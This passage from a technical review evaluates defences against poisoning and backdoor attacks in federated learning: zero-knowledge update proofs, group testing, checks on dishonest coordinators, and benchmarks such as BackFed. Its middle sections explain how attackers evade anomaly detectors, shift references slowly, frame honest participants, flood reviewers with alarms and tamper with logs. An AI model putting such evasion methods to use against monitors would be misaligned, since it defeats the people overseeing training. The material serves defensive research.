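These figures come from RiseFL's own developers, who wrote their own version of EIFFeL because its code was not public. With a million parameters, the other three systems ran out of memory on a machine with 16 GB. RiseFL took 79 seconds and 31 MB of traffic per participant, and 22 minutes for the coordinator. If time and traffic grew in proportion to the model, one round with a billion parameters would take each participant about 22 hours and 31 GB of traffic. Length proofs are therefore practical for a group of hospitals with a small image model, but hardly for language models.

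A length bound also doesn't restrict an update's direction. In the earlier example with five participants, the attacker E reversed its update to (−3, −4), which has a length of 5 and would pass a bound of 6. The bound would reject only E's cruder attempt, (30, 40). Like clipping, the bound limits how much harm E can do in a round, but E can repeat the attack in every round and pass the check each time.

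Zhu and colleagues describe how to extend RiseFL to check the direction of updates. The coordinator publishes a reference vector v, and participants prove that the cosine between their update and v is at least some value α. With v = (4, 2), the trusted update from the FLTrust example, E would fail for any α of zero or more. The coordinator still needs a source for v, such as clean data. Participants also learn v, so an attacker knows exactly what its update has to resemble.

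### Proving more than length

In zPROBE, the reference comes from the current round:

1. The coordinator divides the participants into random groups and runs secure aggregation in each, which reveals only the group's average.
2. For every parameter, it publishes the median of the group averages and a permitted distance from it, based on how much the averages vary.
3. Each participant proves that its update lies within this distance for a random selection of parameters. It has already locked in its update, so it can't adjust it to the published limits.
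4. Everyone who passes takes part in a final secure aggregation.

Because the parameters are selected at random, a few checks can detect widespread tampering. If an attacker alters 30% of the parameters, 15 checks have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁵) of finding at least one altered parameter. With 50 participants and an image model of 273,000 parameters, a round took each participant 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds for secure aggregation alone. But if the attacker alters only 0.1% of the parameters, 15 checks have just a 1.5% chance of finding the change, and a 99.5% chance requires more than 5,000 checks. The method could therefore miss a backdoor confined to a few parameters.

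Ghodsi and colleagues tested three simple attacks with 25% of participants malicious. Accuracy recovered to within 0.6 points of the attack-free level on handwritten digits and within 3 to 7 points on photographs. The design would suggest worse results, because with 12 attackers among 50 participants, fewer than one of the seven groups is free of attackers on average. The published median is therefore usually contaminated, but it can still expose a crude attack. If a quarter of participants send −5 and the rest send 1, the group averages centre on −0.5, which is 1.5 from the honest value and 4.5 from the malicious one. An attacker who stays closer to the honest values would benefit from the contamination.

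Honest participants also risk being rejected. The coordinator can set the permitted distance so that the number who pass never exceeds the number it assumes to be honest. If it does this and assumes that 25% of 50 participants are attackers, it will reject at least 13 participants in every round, even when nobody attacks.

**Checking for backdoors.** In Nguyen and Thai's protocol, each participant searches its own model for a backdoor and proves that it did so correctly. The search removes the neuron that is least active on ordinary test data, then measures accuracy again. Backdoor neurons tend to be inactive on ordinary data, so a model passes if its accuracy drops, which means that even its least active neuron was useful. (The printed algorithm labels this result as a backdoor, but the accompanying theorem and the rest of the protocol treat it as clean.) A model without a backdoor would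 also fail if it had a single superfluous neuron.

For a small network that recognises digits, each participant took about seven minutes to produce a proof with nine repetitions, and the coordinator took 3.5 minutes to check 100 proofs. With nine repetitions, a false proof has about a 3% chance of passing. That is too high because the participant derives the random challenges from a hash of its own data instead of receiving them from the coordinator, so it can retry in private until a false proof passes, which takes about 33 attempts. Meeting the usual cryptographic standard of 2⁻¹²⁸ would take 219 repetitions, or nearly three hours per participant. The extra repetitions help only if each challenge depends on all the repetitions together. The algorithm as printed would let an attacker retry them one at a time.

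**Proofs about training data** can reveal false data that produce a normal-looking update. For example, the water plants' proof shows that their readings obey physical rules, but not that a plant trained on those readings. To show that, the participant would also have to prove every step of its training. The seven minutes above cover only the testing of a small network, so a proof of training would probably take far longer. Even then, a participant could invent plausible readings, train on them correctly, and produce every proof required.

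### Testing the sums of small groups

Group testing looks for tampering without using proofs. The coordinator runs secure aggregation on several overlapping groups of participants, tests each group's merged model, and uses the pattern of bad results to work out who is responsible. *FedGT* (2023) applies this idea to federated learning.

With seven participants and at most one attacker, three groups are enough to identify any attacker: {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 3, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}. If the first and third groups give bad models and the second gives a good one, the attacker must be participant 5, the only one in the first and third groups but not the second. The coordinator learns the three group sums and the total. It cannot calculate any single update from these, but it can use subtraction to find the sums of some smaller groups, such as participants 2, 4 and 6.

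The scheme fails if there are more attackers than it allows for. If participants 1 and 2 are both malicious, the first two groups produce bad models, and the coordinator blames participant 3, who is honest. A single wrong test result also leads to a wrong conclusion, because each of the eight possible patterns points to a different participant or to no one. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, 27% of rounds end in a wrong conclusion. Adding groups would make such errors correctable, but each added group reveals another sum of updates, and seven independent sums would be enough to calculate all seven updates. Ghodsi and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier system that regroups participants several times per round.

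Detection also depends on the damage being visible in a group's model. Larger groups protect privacy better but dilute the attacker's contribution. An accuracy test will miss a backdoor if the test data doesn't contain its trigger.

### Proving that the coordinator ran the detector

So far, we have assumed that the coordinator follows the protocol, though it may try to infer participants' data from their updates. A dishonest coordinator could also skip the tampering checks, exclude a rival's participants on a pretext, or send participants a model designed to extract their data.

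CustodianFL, by Han and colleagues, addresses the first two problems. The coordinator proves that it calculated the similarities, distances and cut-off correctly, without revealing anyone's model. To keep the proof small, the coordinator checks each matrix product by multiplying it by a random vector, a more general form of the row-sum check in AEGIS. Generating the proof took 33 to 100 seconds per round, depending on the model. The proof is 128 bytes long and a participant can check it in three milliseconds, so even a phone could do it. The times are this short only because the detector uses a single layer.

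Han and colleagues describe no step that ties the models in the proof to those that the participants sent, so a dishonest coordinator could prove that it ran the detector correctly on invented models. The coordinator could prevent this suspicion by publishing a commitment to every model it receives, which the sender could then check. The published performance figures cover only the two detection stages, not the merging that follows. This type of proof, Groth16, needs a one-time setup that produces a secret. Anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs, so the coordinator must not run the setup alone.

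CustodianFL does nothing for privacy from the coordinator, which has to see every model in order to score it.

### Testing the models that the coordinator sends

A coordinator that wants a participant's data can alter the model before sending it out. In one such attack, called an active gradient inversion attack, the coordinator makes all the neurons in a layer measure the same thing, such as brightness, with thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on. It also sets the next layer so that all these neurons affect the loss equally. If a batch contains two pictures with brightnesses of 1.5 and 2.5, the first neuron activates for both and the second only for the brighter one. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's isolates the darker picture's contribution, and the division from the start of this section then recovers the picture. In most image models this layer receives processed features,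 which the attacker has to convert back into a picture. The attack can work even under secure aggregation because it separates individual examples within the sum.

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, developed three tests that a participant can run alone:

- **Structure.** Neurons in a normally trained layer differ from one another. The test looks for layers whose neurons are nearly identical or multiples of each other, and for constants that are sorted or evenly spaced.
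- **Loss.** The participant compares the new model's loss on its own data with that of the model it trained last time. Sudden spikes or a much wider spread suggest manipulation.
- **Gradients.** It compares the lengths of the gradients for individual examples under both models. In one attack they collapse, because the coordinator has trained the model to suppress everything except the example it wants.

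Carletti and colleagues tried the tests against four recent attacks on uneven data, in 22 combinations of attack, dataset and number of participants, with ten runs each. The tests caught every attack. With 100 participants, the false positive rate was at most 0.9%. With ten participants, it was close to zero in eight of the 11 combinations, but 7.3%, 24.3% and 33.9% in the other three. Most of the false alarms in the two worst cases came from the loss test. With stricter thresholds, those two rates fell to 3.7% and 4.1%, and the tests still caught nearly every attack.

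Even a 4.1% false-alarm rate is high for a test that runs every round. Over 200 rounds it produces about eight false alarms, so if the coordinator attacks once, only about one alarm in nine is real. A participant that stops training at the first alarm, as the method prescribes, would soon leave an honest project. The researchers measured the perfect detection rate using the attacks' original code, which nobody had designed to evade these tests. An attacker who keeps the model's loss and gradients close to normal would be harder to catch. The loss and gradient tests also assume that the previous model was sound.

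#### Targeted overfitting

A coordinator can also do harm without altering any parameters directly. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2025) studies a coordinator that merges updates honestly for most participants but sends its target a model merged only from the target's own updates. Over several rounds, the model memorises the target's data, which makes it easier to find out whether a certain person's record was in the training data. The AUC of such an attack, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, rose from 0.51 to 0.70 on handwritten digits, from 0.50 to 0.66 on satellite images and from 0.75 to 0.97 on medical images.

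The obvious test is to compare the returned model with the one sent. It fails if the coordinator uses an optimiser that keeps running averages, because the returned model then differs by a varying amount in any case. El Mestari and colleagues instead have the participant poison its own data slightly. It gives false labels to some examples of its rarest class, trains on them and calculates

score = accuracy of its own model on the false labels − accuracy of the returned model on them

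Suppose a participant's own model reproduces 90% of the false labels. An honest merge dilutes them, so the returned model might reproduce only 10%, for a score of 0.80 (0.90 − 0.10). If the coordinator merged only this participant's updates, the returned model might reproduce 85%, for a score of 0.05. A score below the range seen in honest rounds signals possible tampering. A second test plants a small white patch as a backdoor trigger, and a third hides a fingerprint in the model.

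With a single target, all three methods detected the attack within one or two rounds, but the F1 score was at most 0.7. At a score of 0.7 with equal precision and recall, three in ten alarms would be false and three in ten attacks would be missed. False alarms are especially likely for a hospital that holds half of all the data, because the effect of its false labels would persist even after an honest merge. The test may also cause the coordinator's detector to flag participants for poisoning. Choosing the rarest class makes this less likely, but it corrupts examples that are already scarce in the shared model's training data.

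#### Comparing hashes

Both studies assume that the coordinator treats its targets differently from everyone else. Participants who can contact one another could therefore compare hashes of the models they receive, and any difference would expose the coordinator. This check takes almost no effort and avoids the false alarms of a statistical test. It requires a channel that the coordinator does not control, which El Mestari and colleagues rule out in their scenario but a group of hospitals could easily set up. Comparing hashes does not help if the coordinator sends the same altered model to everyone, so the tests for gradient inversion remain useful.

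### Trust, disclosure and cost

| Option | Who must be honest | What the coordinator learns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiseFL | Most participants; the coordinator when it judges proofs | The sum, and who failed | 9 s per participant for 100,000 parameters |
| zPROBE | Most participants; the coordinator throughout | Averages of small groups, and who failed | 0.5 s per participant for 273,000 parameters |
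| Group testing | All but a few participants; the coordinator throughout | Sums of small groups | One secure aggregation and one test per group |
| Proof of a backdoor check | The coordinator throughout | The sum, and who failed | 7 minutes per participant for a small network, at too weak a setting |
| CustodianFL's proof | Most participants; at least one party to the setup | Every update | 33 to 100 s for the coordinator |
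| Tests for gradient inversion | The coordinator in the previous round | Nothing extra | Seconds per round; false positive rates of up to 33.9% |
| False-label test | The coordinator in the rounds that set the threshold | Nothing extra | Some mislabelled data; F1 of at most 0.7 |
| Comparing hashes | At least one other participant | Nothing extra | Almost none, but needs a separate channel |

A group that distrusts both its members and its coordinator will want to combine several of these methods, but some are incompatible. CustodianFL's detector needs access to the models that secure aggregation hides. A RiseFL proof is easier to reuse, because anyone who has the commitment can check it. The coordinator could publish the proofs and commitments so that participants could confirm that it excluded only those whose proofs failed. This would not work with zPROBE, because checking its proofs requires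 a secret key that only the coordinator holds.

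## How detectors are attacked and how much damage gets through

An attacker who knows how a detector works can attack the detector as well as the model. The five main ways are to stay within honest variation, shift the reference slowly, get honest participants blamed, exhaust the reviewers with alarms, and compromise the logs or the detector itself.

### Early attacks on anomaly detectors

Researchers measured such attacks in network security years before federated learning existed. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) examined a detector for Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and flagged traffic outside these patterns as suspicious. It learned the patterns from recent traffic,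 so an intruder at one node could add irregular traffic one week to hide an attack the next.

When trained on clean data, a PCA-based detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% extra traffic to the affected links during training doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the intruder instead increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, an attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* found that slow poisoning requires far less added traffic than poisoning all at once and takes only moderately longer. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) then developed a defence against three poisoning schemes. Some detectors are harder to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that autoencoders for industrial control systems were more robust than expected.

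The EU-funded SHERPA project studied a detector that many computers train together. Each computer counts which programs start which others, and a coordinator adds up the counts. Rare combinations raise an alarm, so an attacker wants a malicious combination to look common. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, report that combining the counts with the median or the trimmed mean badly degraded the shared detector when participants' data differed. These methods also failed to stop poisoning when few participants had seen a given combination. If only three honest participants have data on a program, a handful of attackers can outnumber them, even in a network of thousands.

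Marchal and colleagues recommend a four-step method: analyse the threats, simulate the attacks, find features that separate poisoned from honest submissions, and validate a detector that uses those features. Their detector did better than the alternatives they tested. However, they chose its features after studying attacks they designed, so it might miss a different attack.

### Staying within honest variation

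The more honest updates vary, the more room an attacker has to hide among them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this defeats any merging rule without a memory, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. However long training lasts, there are problems on which the model's expected loss stays above the best possible value by an amount proportional to

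δσ² / μ

Here δ is the share of malicious participants, σ² the variance of honest gradients and μ the curvature of the loss. Halving δ halves this minimum error, but more training rounds do not reduce it. The bound applies even when all participants' data come from the same source.

The countermeasure is to track each participant over time. Karimireddy and colleagues have participants send a running average of their gradients (momentum) instead of the latest gradient. A constant bias then stands out from random variation, as it does in a cumulative-sum test. With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9, the bias an attacker can hide is about a quarter as large as it would be without momentum.

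Both methods require stable identities. If a different group of participants could be malicious in each round, the lower bound would apply to every method, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, possibly with identification, which an open network may not want to do. They also call permanently removing suspects a high-risk decision.

Attackers who know how a detector works do not always evade it. SENTINEL caught every attacker who imitated its moving average, though that attack was crude. But more than half of the falsified batches that were adapted to the water plants' rules got through.

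### A bound on the damage

Suppose 4 of 20 participants are malicious and the detector rejects any update further than T from the honest mean. If the coordinator takes a plain average, the attackers can move it by at most

(4 / 20) · T = 0.2T

per round. If they push in the same direction for 100 rounds, they add up to 20T. With a random direction in each round, the typical total would be only about 2T, because the pushes partly cancel out.

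The calculation assumes that the detector knows the honest mean, that all updates have equal weight, that everyone takes part in every round, and that T stays constant. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions change.

| Situation | Shift per round | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.20T | 20T |
| The detector measures T from the average of all updates, including malicious ones | 0.25T | 25T |
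| The detector wrongly excludes 6 of the 16 honest participants at random | 0.29T | 29T |
| Each attacker claims ten times as much data as an honest participant | 0.71T | 71T |
| The coordinator bans all four attackers after 12 rounds | 0.20T until the ban | 2.4T |

False positives therefore harm honest participants and help the attacker. The fourth row shows why a coordinator should verify or cap the amount of data participants claim to have.

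The bound covers only what the attackers add directly. Honest participants compute their next updates from the altered model, and those updates usually reverse some of the shift. If they correct 5% of the accumulated shift each round, the total levels off at about 4T instead of reaching 20T. Honest participants won't correct a backdoor if their data never contain the trigger, because the backdoor doesn't affect their loss. In unstable training, honest updates can amplify a small error.

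An update close to the mean can also do a lot of damage if the attacker concentrates the change in a few parameters. In the earlier example with a million parameters, honest updates are typically about 10 from the mean. A limit of T = 10 would let an attacker change 100 parameters by 1.0 each, a hundred times the normal variation. Separate limits for each layer reduce this risk but create more chances for false positives.

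### Shifting the reference slowly

A detector that keeps learning what is normal can also learn from an attacker. Suppose the reference r is a moving average that gives 10% weight to the latest round, honest participants always send 0, and the detector accepts anything within T of r. If the 4 attackers among 20 participants always send r + T, the reference changes to

0.9r + 0.1 · 0.2 · (r + T) = 0.92r + 0.02T

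The shared reference levels off at 0.25T because the honest participants keep pulling it back. If the detector instead compares each participant only with its own past, honest participants can't correct the attacker's reference, which moves by 0.1T per round and reaches 10T after 100 rounds. Individual histories are fairer to participants with unusual data, but they are easier to poison.

Attackers can exploit even a reference taken from the whole group if they can see it. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses a reference the coordinator sends to participants. The attack reduced accuracy by up to 33% in image classification. The paper also proposes a repaired defence.

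An operator can keep a second, frozen reference from rounds known to be honest and raise an alarm when the moving reference drifts too far from it. But honest updates also change as the model learns, so the operator has to renew the frozen reference from time to time, and whoever controls the renewal can poison it.

### Getting honest participants blamed

Attackers can make an honest participant look suspicious by changing what the detector compares it with. Suppose five honest participants send 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The median is 5 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so the participants who sent 2 and 8 both score 2.0 in absolute value, below the usual cut-off of 3.5. If three attackers join and all send 5, the median absolute deviation falls to 0.5. The same two participants now score 4.0, so the detector flags them but not the attackers, who score 0.

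Little direct evidence shows how much harm such framing does. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked Multi-Metrics, a detector that compares all updates with one another and keeps the 30% of participants with the lowest suspicion scores. The attackers lowered their own scores and raised those of honest participants. With four attackers among 20 participants, the backdoor worked in 98.9% of attempts. The experiment combined framing with ordinary evasion, so it doesn't show how much the framing contributed.

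In a pipeline, an attacker can also get the next honest machine blamed for a corrupted activation. SENTINEL prevents this by marking tainted batches, but only if it detects the original error.

A coordinator can set a minimum spread based on honest rounds, so that a cluster of similar updates cannot make the cut-off too strict. In the example, a minimum of 1 would clear both participants. This minimum makes the detector less sensitive when honest updates become more alike. Before banning a participant, the coordinator should also look for evidence beyond the influence of other participants, such as a repeated computation. Signed updates prevent an attacker from sending updates in someone else's name.

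### Exhausting the reviewers

An attacker can also trigger so many alarms that nobody has time to investigate the important ones. Suppose reviewers can handle 30 alarms a day. If there are 100 alarms in a day, two of them real, and the reviewers choose at random, they will miss both real ones 49% of the time. The operator may also raise the threshold to reduce the workload, which would let more tampering through.

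Few studies have measured this attack in distributed training. The closest evidence comes from *Antidote*, which found that poisoning a network detector disrupted the balance between false positives and missed attacks. A poisoned reference can therefore produce extra false alarms without any decoys.

Grouping alarms by participant and likely cause reduces the number of cases. If 70 of the 100 alarms come from two accounts, reviewers have at most 32 cases. An attacker with many accounts can spread the alarms out, so the limit should also apply to groups of accounts that behave alike. Lowering suspects' weight before review immediately benefits an attacker who frames honest participants. Marchal and colleagues recommend considering a managed monitoring service when the automatic detector is not precise enough. Such a service adds a running cost and another organisation to trust.

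Attackers might be able to exploit automatic rules for handling mass alarms. SENTINEL drops all the flags when more than half of a pipeline stage is flagged at once, so an attacker who could trigger that many flags might clear its own record. Pausing the stage instead would be safer, but would let the attacker stop training.

### Compromising the logs or the detector

None of the statistical protections help if an intruder can change the detector's output. Someone with access to the coordinator could raise one participant's threshold, delete its strikes or replace its history with a normal one. The detector would still catch other attackers, so it would appear to work.

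An outside auditor can look for this by running a separate copy of the detector on saved submissions and comparing the scores. The coordinator must commit to the submissions before scoring them, for example by sending their hashes to the auditor. Otherwise, an intruder could replace them later. The operator can also feed recorded bad submissions into the live detector and check that it raises an alarm. These test submissions must look like ordinary traffic, or compromised software could recognise them and behave correctly only during the test.

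Keeping the detection method secret offers little protection, since an attacker may be a participant or a former employee. It makes more sense to keep the random choices secret, such as which submissions to repeat, and to withhold exact scores from participants. Withholding scores makes it harder for an honest participant to appeal, so a reviewer who can see the scores should handle appeals.

### Hammer and Anvil: combining two kinds of defence

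Fenaux and colleagues describe a backdoor attack by its deviation, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. They argue that outlier tests and robust aggregation stop large deviations but miss small ones. Fine-tuning, which trains the merged model further on clean data, removes small deviations but not large ones. If an outlier test stops everything above 5 and fine-tuning removes everything below 3, a deviation of 4 survives both. They conjecture that some pairs of defences leave no such gap.

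The study assumed an attacker who knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending its own. It designed attacks on 13 defences but ran only seven, and argued that the other six defences would fail for similar reasons. A defence counted as broken when the backdoor worked in at least half the attempts. The table gives the results for 20 participants and a set of small photographs.

| Defence | Attackers needed to break it alone | Attackers needed after adding fine-tuning | Backdoor success with fine-tuning |
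|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Length limit | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |
| Median of group averages, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94.3% |

The values in the last column are for the number of attackers in the column before it, or for eight attackers where the defence held. Fine-tuning alone failed against one attacker. Four or fewer attackers were enough to break each of the seven defences on the photographs, but breaking FLAME on handwritten digits took eight.

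Only three of the six combinations survived, and fine-tuning did not increase the number of attackers needed to break the two median rules, so choosing one defence of each kind is not enough. The argument also relies too heavily on distance. If a neuron never activates on the clean data, its gradient is zero and fine-tuning leaves its incoming weights unchanged, however small the malicious change was. Backdoor neurons tend to be inactive on ordinary data, so even a small backdoor could survive.

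The coordinator had 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data and slightly less than the average participant's 2,400. More clean data brought little improvement. But the defence by Fenaux and colleagues, like FLTrust, needs clean data that resemble the participants' data. Fine-tuning on English text, for example, could weaken what the model learned from Finnish users. The defence also lowered accuracy. With eight attackers, the three surviving combinations reached 74.9% to 79.6%, compared with 84.6% without a defence.

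**The undefeated defenses have not been proven secure.** Against Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning, the backdoor worked in more than a third of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with three tries would succeed 73% of the time. The three combinations also kept the backdoor's success rate below 50% on unevenly divided photographs and on handwritten digits, where it ranged from 12% to 38%.

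The attacks on the combined defences appear to have mainly targeted the first defence in each pair. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the outlier test must also be the best against the combination. This would follow if only distance mattered, but two equally distant updates can differ in how well they survive fine-tuning. An attack designed against both defences together would be a harder test. The researchers compare their strong attacker to those in cryptography, but confidence there also comes from proofs or years of outsiders trying and failing to break a system. In this work, the same group designed both the attacks and the combinations, and their conjecture about the best attack remains unproven.

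### What uneven data makes impossible

When participants' data differ, some errors are unavoidable. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the value that best fits the data is 0 at four hospitals and 10 at a fifth. The best value for the shared model is 2 if the fifth hospital is honest and 0 if it is malicious. The coordinator receives the same updates in both cases, so whatever value it chooses will be off by at least 1 in one of them.

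Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), turn this argument into a lower bound. For any training method, there are cases in which the loss exceeds the best possible value by an amount proportional to

δζ² / μ

where ζ² measures how much honest participants' gradients differ because of their data. Momentum does not help here, because a lasting difference in data does not average out over time.

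Two experiments on handwritten digits show how merging rules can perform worse. In the first, there was no attack, but some digits were rare and participants' data differed. In the second, the digits were equally common, and 5 of 25 participants copied one honest participant's updates. "Mixing", or bucketing, means that the coordinator averaged random pairs of updates before applying the rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attackers | Accuracy with copying | With copying and mixing |
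|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each coordinate | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The copied updates are genuine, so no test that examines each update on its own could reject them. A search for duplicates would expose exact copies, but it would have to avoid flagging honest participants whose data are similar.

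Mixing, which averages updates in groups, makes them more alike, but one malicious member can corrupt a whole group's average. If 4 of 20 participants are attackers, pairing them produces ten averages, of which up to four (40%) are malicious. Groups of three produce only seven averages, so four malicious ones would be a majority. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that random groups are not guaranteed to make updates more alike in every round. It proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead.

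Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that uneven data also lower the share of attackers that any method can tolerate. They assume that the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean is at most

G² + B² · ‖mean gradient‖²

G² is the disagreement that remains when the mean gradient is zero, and B² describes how much disagreement grows with the mean gradient. The share of attackers must then stay below 1 / (2 + B²). Even below that limit, with f attackers among n participants, the worst-case excess loss is at least

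(1 / 8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

For 4 attackers among 20 participants, this gives:

| B² | Share of attackers must be below | Minimum error, in units of G² / 8μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1/5 | Unlimited |

Most detectors assume an honest majority, which may therefore not be enough. Allouah and colleagues tested four merging rules, all combined with nearest-neighbour averaging, in an experiment with ten honest participants who each held images of only one digit. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious. This fits the theory but does not prove that another rule would have failed at the same point, because they could only estimate B roughly.

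These are worst-case results, and some training problems are easier. If a model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, honest gradients all shrink towards zero near the end of training, and the disagreement between them disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the best solution if there are few enough attackers relative to B². Outside information can also help, because the bounds assume that the coordinator has only what participants send. In the hospital example, inspecting the fifth hospital's records might reveal whether its data are genuine.

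### Countermeasures and their costs

To protect a detector's references, someone other than the coordinator's daily operators should approve any change to the clean data or the frozen record of honest rounds. Collecting and renewing these references takes work, and honest participants whose data are missing from them are at a disadvantage.

**Random checks.** A trusted machine can repeat a random sample of submissions, chosen only after participants have sent them. If it repeats 2% and an attacker tampers 100 times, the chance of catching that attacker is 87%. In the example with four attackers and a limit of T, each would last about 43 of the 100 rounds on average, reducing the maximum damage from 20T to roughly 9T. Repeating 10% would reduce it to about 2T, but requires 10% more computation. The checks complement outlier tests because an attacker who makes small changes needs many rounds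 to do damage. Like full repetition, they require access to the participant's data.

**Rotating verifiers.** Suppose 2 of 20 verifiers work for the attackers. With permanent assignments, each attacker has a 10% chance of getting a verifier who will never report it. If assignments change at random every round, an honest verifier checks each attacker in 90% of rounds on average. But an honest participant then has a 65% chance of meeting a hostile verifier at least once in ten rounds. Requiring two verifiers to agree lowers the risk of a false accusation to about 0.5% per round, but lets an attacker escape in about 19% of rounds. Verifiers also have to hand over their references and strike records, and a hostile one could alter them unless others hold signed copies.

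**Separate log custody.** The coordinator can send each log entry to another organisation as soon as it is written, so that an intruder has to compromise both to change the record unnoticed. Sending only hashes takes little storage and keeps updates private, but a deleted entry can't be restored from its hash. Full copies allow entries to be restored, but they take more storage and create a second place from which private data might leak. Neither option helps if the coordinator was already compromised when it wrote the entry. To guard against that, participants can send signed records of their submissions directly to the second organisation.

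## Testing a detector before relying on it

Published detection rates often come from tests that are easier than real use. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found six recurring weaknesses in their experiments.

| Weakness | Share of the 50 papers | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% use only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | The model withstands attacks even if the defence does little |
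| Even data | About 50% | Honest updates lie close together, so malicious ones stand out |
| Slow training method | About 40% | Attackers get more rounds, so the defence has more damage to prevent |
| Small scale | All but 24% leave out large networks of devices | Everyone takes part in every round, which gives the detector a history it would not have with phones |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | The test says nothing about attackers who adapt |
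| Overall accuracy only | All but 4% | Losses for individual participants stay hidden |

### What changed in three repeated tests

Khan and colleagues re-tested three published methods, mostly with 20% of participants malicious. For the trimmed mean, the choice of data mattered most. An attack reduced the model's accuracy by at most 2% on MNIST, but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On pictures of clothing, accuracy under attack was 84% when the data were almost even and 59% when they were very uneven. A stronger attack, which adjusts to the data in every round, lowered the 59% to 51%. Without an attack, the same unevenness reduced accuracy only from 89% to 86%.

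FLDetector, which predicts each participant's next update from its earlier ones, made no errors on MNIST or the clothing pictures. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer, it missed every attacker. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack against it in which the attacker works out what the coordinator will predict and adds a disturbance about as large as the usual prediction error. Across 32 combinations of dataset, training method and attacker share, FLDetector missed at least some attackers in 30, including 20 in which it missed them all. In one MNIST test, it missed every attacker and flagged 45% of the honest participants.

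FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model from stored updates, raised an MNIST model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to its original 92%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models remained 11 and 19 points below their original accuracy. FedRecover also depends on a detector to remove the attackers first. When that detector missed 30% of attackers and wrongly removed 30% of honest participants, the recovered model reached only 67% accuracy instead of 82%. In one comparison with the same number of fresh updates from participants, retraining from scratch reached about 80% accuracy and FedRecover about 76%.

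The training method used in a test can also exaggerate a defence's benefit. In FedRecover's original MNIST test, participants sent one gradient per round for 2,000 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging, training took 50 rounds and the attack lowered accuracy only from 98% to 96%, so there was little lost accuracy to recover.

### BackFed: the same conditions for every detector

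Results from different papers are hard to compare because each research group chooses its own data, attackers and schedule. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark for running 14 backdoor attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions. They also found errors in published code. One attack used pixel values that no real image can have, and became much weaker after they corrected this. The code for another attack contained a faulty version of DeepSight, a detector that inspects and clusters the submitted models, so the attack looked better at evading DeepSight than it was.

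In the main tests, the attacker controls 10% of participants, who tamper whenever the coordinator picks them. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. The table shows the results for a trigger made of a small fixed patch. BackdoorIndicator plants a test task in the shared model and checks how well it survives in the models that participants return.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: precision / recall | FEMNIST: precision / recall | Honest updates flagged in rounds without attackers |
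|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4% / 12% | 14% / 69% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 7% / 10% | 58% / 94% | 25.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 83% / 83% | 26% / 26% | 0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 11% / 67% | 30% / 43% | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 40% / 20% | 11% / 21% | 5% |

Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best detector, but they told it how many attackers were present in each round. Its false positive rate of 0% follows from this, because it removes nobody when the number is zero. It also lost its lead on FEMNIST, where DeepSight did far better. FLDetector had exactly the same precision and recall on CIFAR-10 against all five attacks, which suggests that its decisions there did not depend on the attack at all. (The last column comes from a separate test, for which Dao and colleagues do not name the dataset.)

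Recall means little without the other figures, as BackdoorIndicator's results show. Against a trigger divided among several attackers, the detector had 100% recall but only 13.7% precision on CIFAR-10. The coordinator picks ten of 100 participants per round, and rounds with at least one attacker contain about 1.5 attackers on average. Flagging every participant in those rounds would also give 100% recall, with a precision of about 15%.

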